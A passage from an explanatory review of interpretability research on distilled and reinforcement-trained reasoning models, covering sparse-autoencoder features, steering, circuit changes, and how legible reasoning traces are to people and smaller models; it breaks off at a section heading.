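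Steering with these features had mixed results. Of the 46, nine raised accuracy on MATH-500 by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by as much as four. The researchers then tested the best nine, and one that shortened traces, on more benchmarks. The most successful feature raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%. This is a gain of only four problems out of 30, and the feature was the best of ten, so luck may explain part of it. The feature also made traces slightly shorter on all three benchmarks, so the gain didn't come from longer reasoning.

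Galichin and colleagues also asked whether the 46 features existed before distillation. They trained an autoencoder on the original Llama model with general text, then continued training the autoencoder with R1's traces, the distilled model's activations, or both. They counted a feature as present if the new autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features found |
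|---|---|---|
| Original | General | 0% |
| Original | R1's traces | 4% |
| Distilled | General | 0% |
| Distilled | R1's traces | 60% or 51%, depending on the order of training |

If the features only detected the word "wait" in the input, the original model should also have them when it reads the same traces. The 4% figure therefore suggests that distillation changed something, although it may only have rotated directions that already existed in the original model.

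The last row also reveals a problem with the method. Its dictionary covers the same model and the same kind of traces in which the researchers found the 46 features, yet at least 40% of those features have no close match in it. Galichin and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their shortcut of adapting an old dictionary instead of training a new one. But new dictionaries also differ from each other, because training starts from random numbers that can lead to partly different sets of features. Another training run on the same model could therefore give a count other than 46.

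A more serious objection is that these methods may find cue words instead of reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. Reasoning can take many forms, so its trace in the activations may be spread over many directions, while a word such as "wait" always looks much the same. Suppose the cue has strength 1 along one direction and the reasoning has total strength 1 spread over 100 others, or about 0.1 in each. If the sparsity penalty removes everything weaker than 0.2, it keeps the cue and deletes about 95 of the 100 reasoning components. By the paper's theorem, at most 5.4% of the reasoning's squared strength survives on average.

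They then tested real dictionaries, including Galichin's. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words that activate it most (for example, three single words) into the ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded.

For each feature that didn't respond, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature detected and wrote counterexamples, which were either texts without reasoning that activated the feature or paraphrases of reasoning that left it inactive. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

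For the distilled Llama student, 77% of the features responded to inserted words on one dataset and 59% on the other, counting small effects and taking each feature's strongest response across several ways of inserting the words. With large effects only, the figures are 46% and 25%. Ma and colleagues selected their features differently from Galichin and colleagues, so they didn't directly test the 46 features from the earlier work. Gemini also had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a feature closely but imperfectly tied to reasoning would probably fail. Still, a feature's label shouldn't mention reasoning until someone has tried to disprove it with tests like these. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) already uses the insertion test as a filter and adds a second filter that deletes the cue words.

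### Finding, labelling and using the features

Candidate features have become fairly easy to find. Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1* lets anyone browse a dictionary that a team at Fudan University made for the distilled Llama model. But the studies above mostly examine one layer at a time, and reasoning depends on many layers. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from the original Llama model and the distilled one. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by 60 points or more for the most important layers, which were in the early and middle parts of both models.

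In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. They trained small sparse networks to reproduce only what distillation had changed in its MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. These networks used between 0.1 and 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for a typical description of a full MLP, so by number of features, the change made by distillation is easier to describe than the model itself.

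A language model classified about 48% of these features as general language features, 37% as responding to technical content and, surprisingly, only 9% as related to typical reasoning behaviour.

To label features, Hu and colleagues had a language model describe each one from the passages where it was most active. They then tested whether the description could be used to identify other such passages. The descriptions scored 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.80 for descriptions of individual neurons and 0.50 for guessing. On passages drawn from the feature's whole range of activity, the score fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, so the labels describe weaker activity less well. None of these studies ran the same labelling test on both a student and its original, so there is no direct evidence that distillation makes features easier or harder to label.

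A feature's label can predict the text well and still overstate what the model is doing. In one of Hu's examples, the student has correctly worked out that an answer is 70, and its most likely next word is "wait". The researchers traced which features contributed to this prediction and found that the number 70 contributed almost nothing and that no features checked it. The main contributions came from features that promote hesitation words and features that respond to the formatting of the prompt. The changes from distillation therefore looked more like a reflex than a verification step, though the student may still check its answer in parts of the network that distillation did not change.

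Hu and colleagues then removed all 5,623 features of these two kinds, about 2.5% of the dictionary. "Wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, and responses became about half as long. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. Much of the student's visible hesitation therefore wasn't helping it reach the answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) gives a reason to expect these mixed results, since "wait" sometimes comes before the model settles on an answer and sometimes after, when the model is only rechecking.

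Researchers can therefore use features to control how long a student thinks, but they have shown much less control over how well it reasons. Controlling length may not require features. Kim and colleagues removed the part of the weight changes that students of long-reasoning teachers had in common, and hesitation words fell to between 0.2% and 10% of their former level. But this part made up 47% to 72% of the total squared size of the changes, and removing it worked clearly better than removing the largest components of the change for only four of nine combinations of teacher and student.

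Steering may also be less predictable in R1 itself. The interpretability company Goodfire trained two autoencoders on the full 671-billion-parameter model and described its first experiments in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025). Steering worked only after the model had written its usual opening, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. With some features, stronger steering made R1 return to its original behaviour before its text became incoherent. Goodfire hadn't studied either effect systematically, but if they are common, a failed steering test is poor evidence that a feature's label is wrong, because the steering may have started too early or been too strong.

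## What reinforcement learning and distillation each change inside the network

A network that has learned to reason may have developed new features, or it may use its base model's features in new ways. Its activations would be easier to interpret if training mostly reuses existing features, because researchers have already labelled many of them in base models and could start from those labels instead of redoing much of that work.

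### A direction that the base model already had

The clearest single case of reuse concerns backtracking. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student. The student wrote 300 traces, and GPT-4o marked the places where it backtracked. The researchers then ran both the student and the original Llama model on these traces and computed a direction for each model at layer 10:

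v = (average activation shortly before backtracking) − (average activation overall)

"Shortly before" means about 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. Directions taken from those earlier tokens worked better than ones taken from the backtracking itself.

Steering the student with the original model's direction made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and the student's own direction worked about equally well. Neither direction produced any backtracking in the original model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Some similarity is expected because both come from the same text, but that doesn't explain why they cause backtracking only in the student.

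When Ward and colleagues applied the model's output step directly to the original model's direction, neither "wait" nor "but" became more likely. They think the direction represents something more abstract, though they don't know what, and that the student has learned to respond to it by backtracking. The direction is active through much of a trace. It sometimes appears when the student doesn't backtrack and is sometimes absent before the student does, so it is probably only one of several triggers. They tested only one student model.

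This seems to conflict with Galichin and colleagues, who found almost none of the same student's 46 reasoning features in the original model. But they used sparse autoencoders, which are designed to find features that are usually inactive and could easily miss a direction that is active most of the time.

A researcher who had steered the original Llama model with this direction would have concluded that it had nothing to do with backtracking. So even when reasoning training reuses a feature, a label made before that training may still describe what the feature responds to but no longer describe what it causes.

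### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested reuse on a larger scale and compared the two kinds of training. If a reasoning model has only learned when to use abilities its base model already had, the base model should reason almost as well when something else controls when it uses each one.

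The researchers studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project that applies reinforcement learning directly to Qwen base models, much as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Four are students of R1. The last, QwQ-32B, is a Qwen model trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. For each pair, they followed three steps:

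1. **Find categories of reasoning.** The reasoning model writes traces for 12,102 exam questions. The researchers average the activations within each sentence and train a very small sparse autoencoder on the averages. Its dictionary has only 5 to 15 features, and at most three can be active in a sentence. A language model then names each feature from example sentences. Two of the names are "Applying Known Formulas" and "Stating Intermediate Results".
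2. **Train a vector for each category.** The base model reads the reasoning model's traces. Wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, the autoencoder assigns a category. Training then adjusts that category's vector so that adding it to the base model's activations makes the reasoning model's token more likely. A small extra network learns how strongly to add it.
3. **Run a hybrid.** The base model writes the answer while the reasoning model reads along. Where they agree on the next token, the program does nothing. Where they disagree, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The base model's weights never change.

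In one example, the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The answer is 17. The 32-billion-parameter base model gets it wrong. The hybrid makes an estimate, checks it, rejects it as too low, and tries specific values until it reaches 17.

Small dictionaries like these are also more reproducible than large ones. Venhoff and colleagues trained one five times from different random starting points, and on average 93.3% of the features in one run had a close match in another. An earlier study of large dictionaries found about 30%. But 15 categories can describe reasoning only coarsely.

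### How much of the gap the hybrid closes

The researchers measure success by the share of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model that the hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Two of the pairs use the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. In the reinforcement learning comparison, the base model scored 61.1% on MATH-500, the hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%. The hybrid therefore recovered 20.7 of the 34.7 points between the base and reasoning models, or about 60%. In the distillation comparison, the scores were 61.0%, 66.4% and 97.5%, so the hybrid recovered 5.4 of 36.5 points, or about 15%.

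| Reasoning model | Training | Recovery, school mathematics | Recovery, MATH-500 | Tokens steered, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83% | 95% | 6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71% | 83% | 5% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 88% | 50% | 6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 12% |
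| R1 student, Qwen 1.5B | Distillation | −3% | 6% | 12% |
| R1 student, Llama 8B | Distillation | −3% | 1% | 13% |
| R1 student, Qwen 14B | Distillation | 22% | 18% | 13% |
| R1 student, Qwen 32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% | 23% |

The average recovery for the four models trained by reinforcement learning is 76% when a third set of mathematics problems is included. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, but their detailed results give that figure only if QwQ-32B is counted with the distilled models. The four distilled models alone average 8.5%.

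They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also adds new ones. This fits the two training objectives, because only distillation trains a model to reproduce text it might never have written itself.

Recovery was close to zero for the two smallest students and averaged nearly 20% for the two largest. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that a large base model already knows more of what the teacher demonstrates. But for models trained with reinforcement learning, recovery on MATH-500 was much lower in the two larger models than in the two smaller ones. The smallest model had gained only 9 points from its training, so there was little to recover. The largest had gained 35 points, and the hybrid did not recover about 40% of that gain. "Mostly when" therefore describes the small models better than the large ones.

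QwQ-32B may be the most informative case in practice, because R1 and many other reasoning models also combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Its results resemble those of the 32-billion-parameter student, which suggests, though from only one model, that later reinforcement learning doesn't undo the changes made by imitation.

### Controls and confounds

The hybrid relies heavily on the reasoning model, which determines where to steer and in which direction. To test which parts of the method mattered, the researchers replaced them one at a time in two of the Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs, 1.5B and 32B. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap in both, averaged over school mathematics and MATH-500.

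| Change to the hybrid | Recovery, 1.5B and 32B |
|---|---|
| Random category at each steered token | 20% to 28% |
| Random vectors of the same length | −28% and −13% |
| Random vectors and random categories | −8% and −1% |
| Random positions in the text | −8% and 28% |

A negative figure means the hybrid did worse than the base model alone. The hybrid therefore needs the trained vectors and the right category, and choosing the right moment also helps.

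They didn't run these controls on the distilled pairs. Without them, we can't tell whether the categories contributed to the result for the 32-billion-parameter student. The full method recovered about 23% for that student on the same two benchmarks, no more than random categories recovered in the models trained by reinforcement learning.

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery could mean either that distillation changed how the student reasons or that their method failed to find the right vectors. Adding one of a few vectors at a single layer is a very restricted way to change a model, and another method might recover more.

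The two groups also differ in training data and method, since the students learned from R1's samples while the Open-Reasoner-Zero models learned from their own attempts at other problems. A vector trained to predict R1's next token must reproduce R1's conversational style as well as its reasoning, so some of the missing recovery could be due to style. At 1.5 billion parameters, even the base models differ, because DeepSeek started from Qwen's mathematics model. A cleaner test would distil an Open-Reasoner-Zero model's traces into its own base model, so that both reasoning models write in the same style.

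### Attention heads that appear and disappear

Another way to look for new mechanisms is to check which attention heads a model uses. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on the same set of problems in two ways, by imitating reasoning traces and by outcome-based reinforcement learning. Every 100 steps, they estimated the model's circuit, the components and connections that contribute most to a particular behaviour. They called a head "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's.

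Training by imitation added many attention heads to the circuit. About half appeared within the first 100 steps, and most were still there at the end. During reinforcement learning, a smaller number of heads entered and left the circuit as the reward fluctuated, and few remained in the final model. The models distilled from R1 also had many emergent heads, and they kept about two thirds of the heads in the original circuit.

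This matches the hybrid results, but the evidence that the new heads do the reasoning is weak. When Park and colleagues switched off some of them in R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a loss of one problem out of 30. On AIME 2025 it lost three problems. Switching off new heads in the 7-billion-parameter student raised its AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Park and colleagues also ran a pilot test of a gentler intervention, replacing a head's output with its average instead of zero. This lowered the smaller student's score on another competition from about 60% to about 50%, whether they chose new heads or heads from the original model's circuit.

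The method may also pick up differences in style, because the researchers found the circuits by contrasting typical openings of the two models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the molecular". Some of the emergent heads may therefore have more to do with how a reasoning model begins its answers than with how it solves problems.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, was 40 times higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning. Smaller updates could by themselves leave more of the original circuit in place, but they can't be the whole explanation. In a small Llama model, the learning rates differed by a factor of 200, yet reinforcement learning still activated many heads, in a pattern closer to that of imitation. Park and colleagues suspect that the Llama model was already weaker at mathematics and so had less to reuse. If so,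 the amount of reuse depends on the base model as well as the training method.

A model may not need separate attention heads for reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored 80.0% on AIME 2024 when it wrote a long reasoning trace and 30.0% when it didn't, but Park and colleagues found no heads that it used only when writing the trace.

### How much of the old circuit survives

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) instead asked how many of the original attention heads remain in use. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer science questions. To find the heads that determine the answer in each version of the model, they replaced the heads' activations with those from a slightly changed question.

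The original circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads. Of those 297, 52% were still in the circuit after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning.

Chance alone would produce much of this overlap. The fine-tuned model's circuit had about 265 heads, and 265 heads picked at random would include 46% of the original circuit. For the reinforcement-trained model, with 296 heads, chance would give 51%. The overlap was therefore only 6 percentage points above chance after fine-tuning, compared with 17 after reinforcement learning. Some of the apparent loss could also be noise in the search, and measuring how well two searches of the unchanged model agree would help show how much.

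The reinforcement learning run started from the fine-tuned model, so if the measurements are right, it brought back heads that fine-tuning had dropped. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) surveys other studies in which reinforcement learning partly repaired the side effects of earlier fine-tuning. Even after such repair, a model may not resemble one trained by reinforcement learning alone, as QwQ-32B shows.

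Rojas Nunez and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's outputs more than fine-tuning did, but changed its circuit less. A large change in a model's outputs is therefore not a reliable sign of a large change inside it. However, the researchers studied only one small model answering science questions, and they examined only its attention heads.

### States that last for several sentences

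Heads and features describe a network at one moment, but reasoning training may also change how its activations develop over a trace. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, recorded the activations at the end of each sentence and compressed them to a short list of numbers, z. They then assumed that the model is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own rule for what comes next:

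z(next sentence) = A z(this sentence) + b + noise

Each state has its own A and b, and a table gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. A fitting procedure finds the states without labels for their meaning. Some of them had recognisable roles. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, one state covered 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those in which the model checked its own work.

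Harrasse and colleagues compared three of R1's students and QwQ-32B with their base models. Their most consistent finding was that the reasoning models had "more differentiated" transitions, meaning that the probabilities in the table were further from uniform. But this measure depends on two simpler quantities. If a model stays in its current state with probability p and otherwise moves to any of the other K − 1 states equally often, the distance from uniform is

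p − 1/K

For the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, p hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.79, while the effective number of states rose from 2.6 to 5.3. The formula gives averages of 0.40 and 0.60 for the pair, compared with the reported 0.39 and 0.61, and it is within 0.02 of the reported average for all eight models. The finding therefore adds little beyond the number of states and how long the model stays in each.

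A comparison that fixes the number of states is more convincing. Using five states and only problems that both models solved, Harrasse and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter student stayed in a state for 8.65 sentences on average, compared with 2.86 for its base model. The smallest student averaged 4.73 sentences, compared with 2.18 for its base model. However, each model's activations came from its own traces, so the student may stay in a state longer because it writes longer passages of the same kind. Running the base model on the student's traces would help show whether the two models also differ when they process the same text.

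Some of the base model's dynamics seem to survive distillation. When the researchers used the base model's rules to predict a student's activations, the fit was 25.1% worse than with the student's own rules. In the other direction, the fit was 17.4% worse. They interpret this as a reorganisation of something the base model already had. They also suggest that outcome rewards create persistent states by favouring coherent strategies, but they couldn't test this because they had no model trained by reinforcement learning alone.

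Finally, they steered two base models towards the students' transitions on problems that the base models had failed in all eight attempts. With eight new attempts, the smaller steered model solved 60% of its school mathematics problems. The baseline of zero is misleading because they selected only problems that the models had failed. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. It then has a 57% chance of solving the problem at least once in eight more attempts, even without steering. New unsteered attempts would show how much the steering helped.

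### Students copy how their teacher explores

If distillation gives a student its teacher's way of reasoning, the student's text should also show it. In *ReJump* (2025), Zeng, Zhang and colleagues turned reasoning traces into trees of partial solutions. They had a language model mark each move through the tree as a calculation, a check of earlier work, or a return to an earlier point to try something else. People who checked the trees for MATH-500 traces found about 80% of them correct.

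They then compared R1 with its 14-billion-parameter student and the Qwen model the student was made from. One score, from 0 to 1, measures how similar two trees are in shape. Another measures how similar the sequences of moves are, for example how often a check follows a calculation.

| Similarity to R1 | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Tree shape, MATH-500 | 0.715 | 0.728 |
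| Tree shape, Game of 24 | 0.360 | 0.426 |
| Moves, MATH-500 | 0.771 | 0.878 |
| Moves, Game of 24 | 0.873 | 0.905 |

In Game of 24, the model has to make 24 from four numbers, such as 3, 11, 11 and 12. One solution is (3 − 11/11) × 12. Trying many combinations helps in this task, while most MATH-500 problems have only one or two sensible approaches.

On MATH-500, the student's moves became much more like R1's, but the shape of its trees hardly changed. The student had learned when R1 checks and backtracks, but its attempted solutions were correct no more often than its base model's. This agrees with the evidence from activations that much of a student's hesitation is automatic.

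Reinforcement learning had a different effect, which depended on the task. As training went on, a small Qwen model playing Game of 24 jumped between solutions that were further apart. A larger one on MATH-500 made shorter jumps, and more of its attempts succeeded. Zeng and colleagues therefore think reinforcement learning adapts exploration to what the task rewards. A distilled model, by contrast, starts with its teacher's habits, whether or not they suit its own abilities.

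### Using tools built on the base model

Before using a base model's labelled dictionary of features to study a reasoning model made from it, a researcher should find out whether the reasoning model's training included imitation of another model's traces. If the training used only reinforcement learning, the old dictionary is a reasonable place to start. If it included imitation, even as a first stage, the dictionary will probably miss more features, and the researcher should train a new one on the reasoning model's own traces.

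None of these studies tests that advice directly. To do so, a researcher would apply the base model's dictionary to both kinds of reasoning model, measure how much of their activations it fails to reconstruct, and check whether the old labels still predict when each feature is active. The researcher would also have to repeat the steering tests, because an old feature can acquire a new effect, as the backtracking direction did.

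According to the survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, the layers that matter most for mathematics stay largely the same after reasoning training, so researchers can probably keep studying the same ones. Reasoning models also seem to use about as many layers as their base models, so their improvement comes from writing more text rather than from doing more computation per token.

However, reuse makes only part of the problem easier. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use its abilities, then a dictionary of those abilities leaves out most of what the training changed. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a rule coordinating many steps across a trace is hard to break down into individual features. Their hybrid doesn't explain that rule either, because it gets each decision from the full reasoning model, which runs alongside the base model.

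## How well people and weaker models can follow the traces

R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese is the best-known case of outcome-based training producing text that is hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the base model's multilingual training data, and R1-Zero's reward did not penalize it.

### The price of keeping to one language

The language reward that DeepSeek added for R1 equals the share of a trace's words that are in the target language. If the question is in English and 150 words of a 1,000-word trace are Chinese, the reward is 0.85 instead of 1. If a correct answer is worth 1, the model gains much more by getting the answer right than by writing those 150 words in English. But DeepSeek's algorithm compares 16 attempts at the same question, so when all of them are correct, language accounts for almost all of the difference in their rewards.

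DeepSeek tested how much this reward lowers performance by training its 7-billion-parameter Qwen student with and without it. Language consistency deteriorated without the reward. Adding the reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that some cost is unavoidable. They define drift as the distance between what people would write and what the model writes:

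drift = average over problems x of Σ P(z, y | x) ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) )

P is the probability that a person would write trace z and answer y, π is the model's probability of writing them, and the sum runs over all traces and answers. The paper proves that loosening any limit on drift allows a higher expected reward.

However, under this definition a model also drifts when it stops making human mistakes. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes just like them except that it makes mistakes with probability q. Its drift is 0.9 ln(0.9/(1 − q)) + 0.1 ln(0.1/q), which is 0.37 if the model fails once in a thousand attempts and 1.06 if it fails once in a million. The drift grows without limit as q approaches zero, even though every trace is still in plain English.

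Sullivan and Koller accept that drift can come entirely from the answers. But they argue that if a model writes human-like traces and still reaches correct answers on problems people usually get wrong, it must be using the words differently than people do. The model could instead be writing correct solutions in ordinary English that few people would have thought of, so the theorem doesn't show that better answers require less readable traces.

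The language reward also measures very little of what makes a trace legible. A trace can be impossible to follow even if it is entirely in English, and a reader who knows both languages may have no trouble following a trace that mixes them. Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people switch languages too.

### What people made of R1's traces

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked people how well they could follow reasoning traces. The traces were for questions about overlapping events, such as which other employer someone worked for while at a certain university. Each question came with a list of facts that contained the answer.

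They recruited 100 people online and divided them into four groups of 25. Everyone saw the same five questions and answers, but each group read a different kind of trace:

- R1's original traces
- summaries of R1's traces, written by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations of R1's answers, also written by GPT-4o-mini from the traces
- short correct traces generated by a program, which name the relation between the events and quote the relevant fact

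The participants rated the traces on five-point scales. They also rated their own workload using questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Higher ratings are better in the first three rows of this table, and lower ratings are better in the last three.

| | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Generated traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
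| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| I understood why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but they are probably averages, since a median of whole-number ratings can't be 3.48. R1's traces were rated worst on every question, although their clarity ratings were still slightly above the middle of the scale. People could more or less follow the traces but found it exhausting.

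The researchers' shorter paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), gives the statistical tests. If each of the 25 people who read R1's traces is paired with each of the 25 who read the generated ones, the reader of the generated traces gave the higher predictability rating in about 72% of the 625 pairs, counting ties as half. The difference is clear, although the two groups' ratings overlap.

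Bhambri and colleagues then trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind of trace. R1's traces gave the best accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B, and the generated traces, which people had liked most, gave the worst.

This may depend more on how much the traces contain than on how readable they are. After training on the generated traces, Qwen3-1.7B wrote traces of about 46 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. It answered 52.9% of questions correctly, compared with 60.3% after training on answers alone. A hard proof can't be worked out in two easy-to-read sentences, so these results don't show that readable traces would be poor training material in mathematics.

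The study also measured how well people felt they understood the traces, but didn't test whether they could find a mistake. The generated traces people read were all correct, but a model trained on such traces often writes wrong ones. Qwen3-1.7B named the right relation in only 47% of its traces and quoted the right fact in 79%. A wrong trace has the same neat form as a correct one, so people might well have rated it just as clear.

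### Handing part of a trace to a weaker model

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether two small language models, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B, could use traces from other models. They collected 84,396 traces by running 12 open reasoning models on 7,033 problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic.

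They took traces that ended in a correct answer and cut each one after every third sentence. They gave the reader the problem and the partial trace, let it continue, and checked its answer. First-order transfer utility is the reader's average accuracy over all the cuts:

transfer utility = (1/n) Σ μ(x)

Here μ(x) is the readers' accuracy after seeing the first x% of a trace, and n is the number of cut positions. Roytburg and colleagues grouped the cuts into 50 positions, 2% apart. A smaller example with five positions shows what the score rewards:

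| Share of the trace shown | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 68% |
| Model B | 20% | 20% | 25% | 35% | 100% | 40% |

Both models' full traces lead the reader to the right answer. Model A writes out steps that the reader can build on, while Model B leaves out so much that the reader can do little with its trace until the answer appears.

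These are some of the actual results:

| Reasoning model | Average accuracy | Transfer rank (of 12) | Transfer utility, mathematics | Average trace length, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 34.7% | 581 tokens |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 60.0% | 2,164 tokens |
| R1 | 70% | 3 | 54.9% | 3,456 tokens |
| R1's Qwen 32B student | 68% | 10 | 40.6% | 1,318 tokens |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 58% | 2 | 57.7% | 4,471 tokens |
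| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 52.8% | 1,311 tokens |

OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models came first and second in accuracy but eleventh and ninth in transfer, which fits Roytburg and colleagues' conclusion that the best-performing models rank lowest for transfer. Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 don't fit this conclusion, because they came next in accuracy and ranked first and third in transfer.

Over the 36 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer was −0.39. The reported 95% interval is narrow, from −0.42 to −0.36, but it reflects only the choice of traces, so another set of 12 models could give a very different result. The researchers also limited each trace and answer to 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off models that write long traces. QwQ-32B solved only 40% of the mathematics problems, while Gemma-3-12B, normally a weaker model, solved 83%. If the limit caused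 this, part of the correlation comes from counting models as inaccurate when they ran out of tokens.

Trace length predicted transfer better, with a correlation of +0.68. Long traces probably help because they spell out more intermediate results, but some also reveal the answer early. When Roytburg and colleagues excluded every partial trace that already stated the answer, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth in mathematics and from second to ninth in science. R1 stayed in the top three on all three datasets.

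### R1 and its student

Distillation might make traces less useful to weaker readers. R1's student ranks seven places below R1, even though it reproduces R1's style and the two models are almost equally accurate. The student's mathematics traces are also less than half as long as R1's, so they may leave out steps that a small model needs.

But the study's detailed tables label the teacher R1-0528, an update that DeepSeek released in May 2025, four months after the student, so it isn't the exact model the student learned from. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B is a closer match, because NVIDIA made it by training a Qwen model of the same size on solutions from R1-0528. It ranks second, one place above its teacher. Distillation can therefore produce traces that transfer well or badly, and the difference probably depends on the training data and the length of the traces the student learns to write.

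Readers are also better at judging whether a trace is correct when it comes from the student. Roytburg and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems that most of the reasoning models got wrong. They scored the readers by F1, which is high only if a reader catches most of the wrong traces and flags few correct ones.

| Reader | R1 | R1's Qwen 32B student | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
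| OLMo-3-7B | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

R1's traces and its student's were about equally easy for Phi-3-Mini to check, but the student's were much easier for OLMo-3-7B, a somewhat larger model. Across all the reasoning models, higher transfer went with fewer false alarms in mathematics, but on the science questions no link remained after accounting for length. The readers did little better than guessing on the science questions, presumably because spotting a false statement about chemistry requires knowing some chemistry, however clearly the trace is written.

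### Why people and models can disagree about the same trace

R1's traces were the most tiring for people and among the most useful for small models. The two studies used different tasks and traces, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but there are good reasons to expect such disagreements.

A trace might compute 12 times 17 as 120 + 84 = 204, continue with "wait", and then get 204 again from 170 + 34. A person who followed the first calculation has to read the second to find out that the answer hasn't changed. For a small model, the repetition is another chance to pick up the number it needs. Over several thousand tokens, such repetition could lower people's ratings while raising transfer utility.

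A model can also use a trace without following its reasoning. If the answer appears halfway through, the model only has to copy it. Seeing the answer early doesn't help a person judge whether each step makes sense. However, a person may be satisfied with a summary that omits calculations a weak model would need to continue the reasoning. Some developers show users a summary instead of the raw trace, and people's ratings of that summary are not evidence about the trace itself.

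When Roytburg and colleagues repeated part of their test with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the reader, reasoning models built on Qwen rose an average of two places in the mathematics ranking. This suggests that models can more easily continue text from their own family. People do not have this advantage, so a developer who checks traces only with a related model could overestimate how readable they are to anyone else.

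Roytburg and colleagues tested no human readers. To compare people with models properly, researchers would have to give both the same partial traces and the same task, such as finishing the solution or finding an error. If people also rated the traces for clarity, their ratings could show whether they recognise the traces they can use.

### Distillation as a pressure towards legible traces

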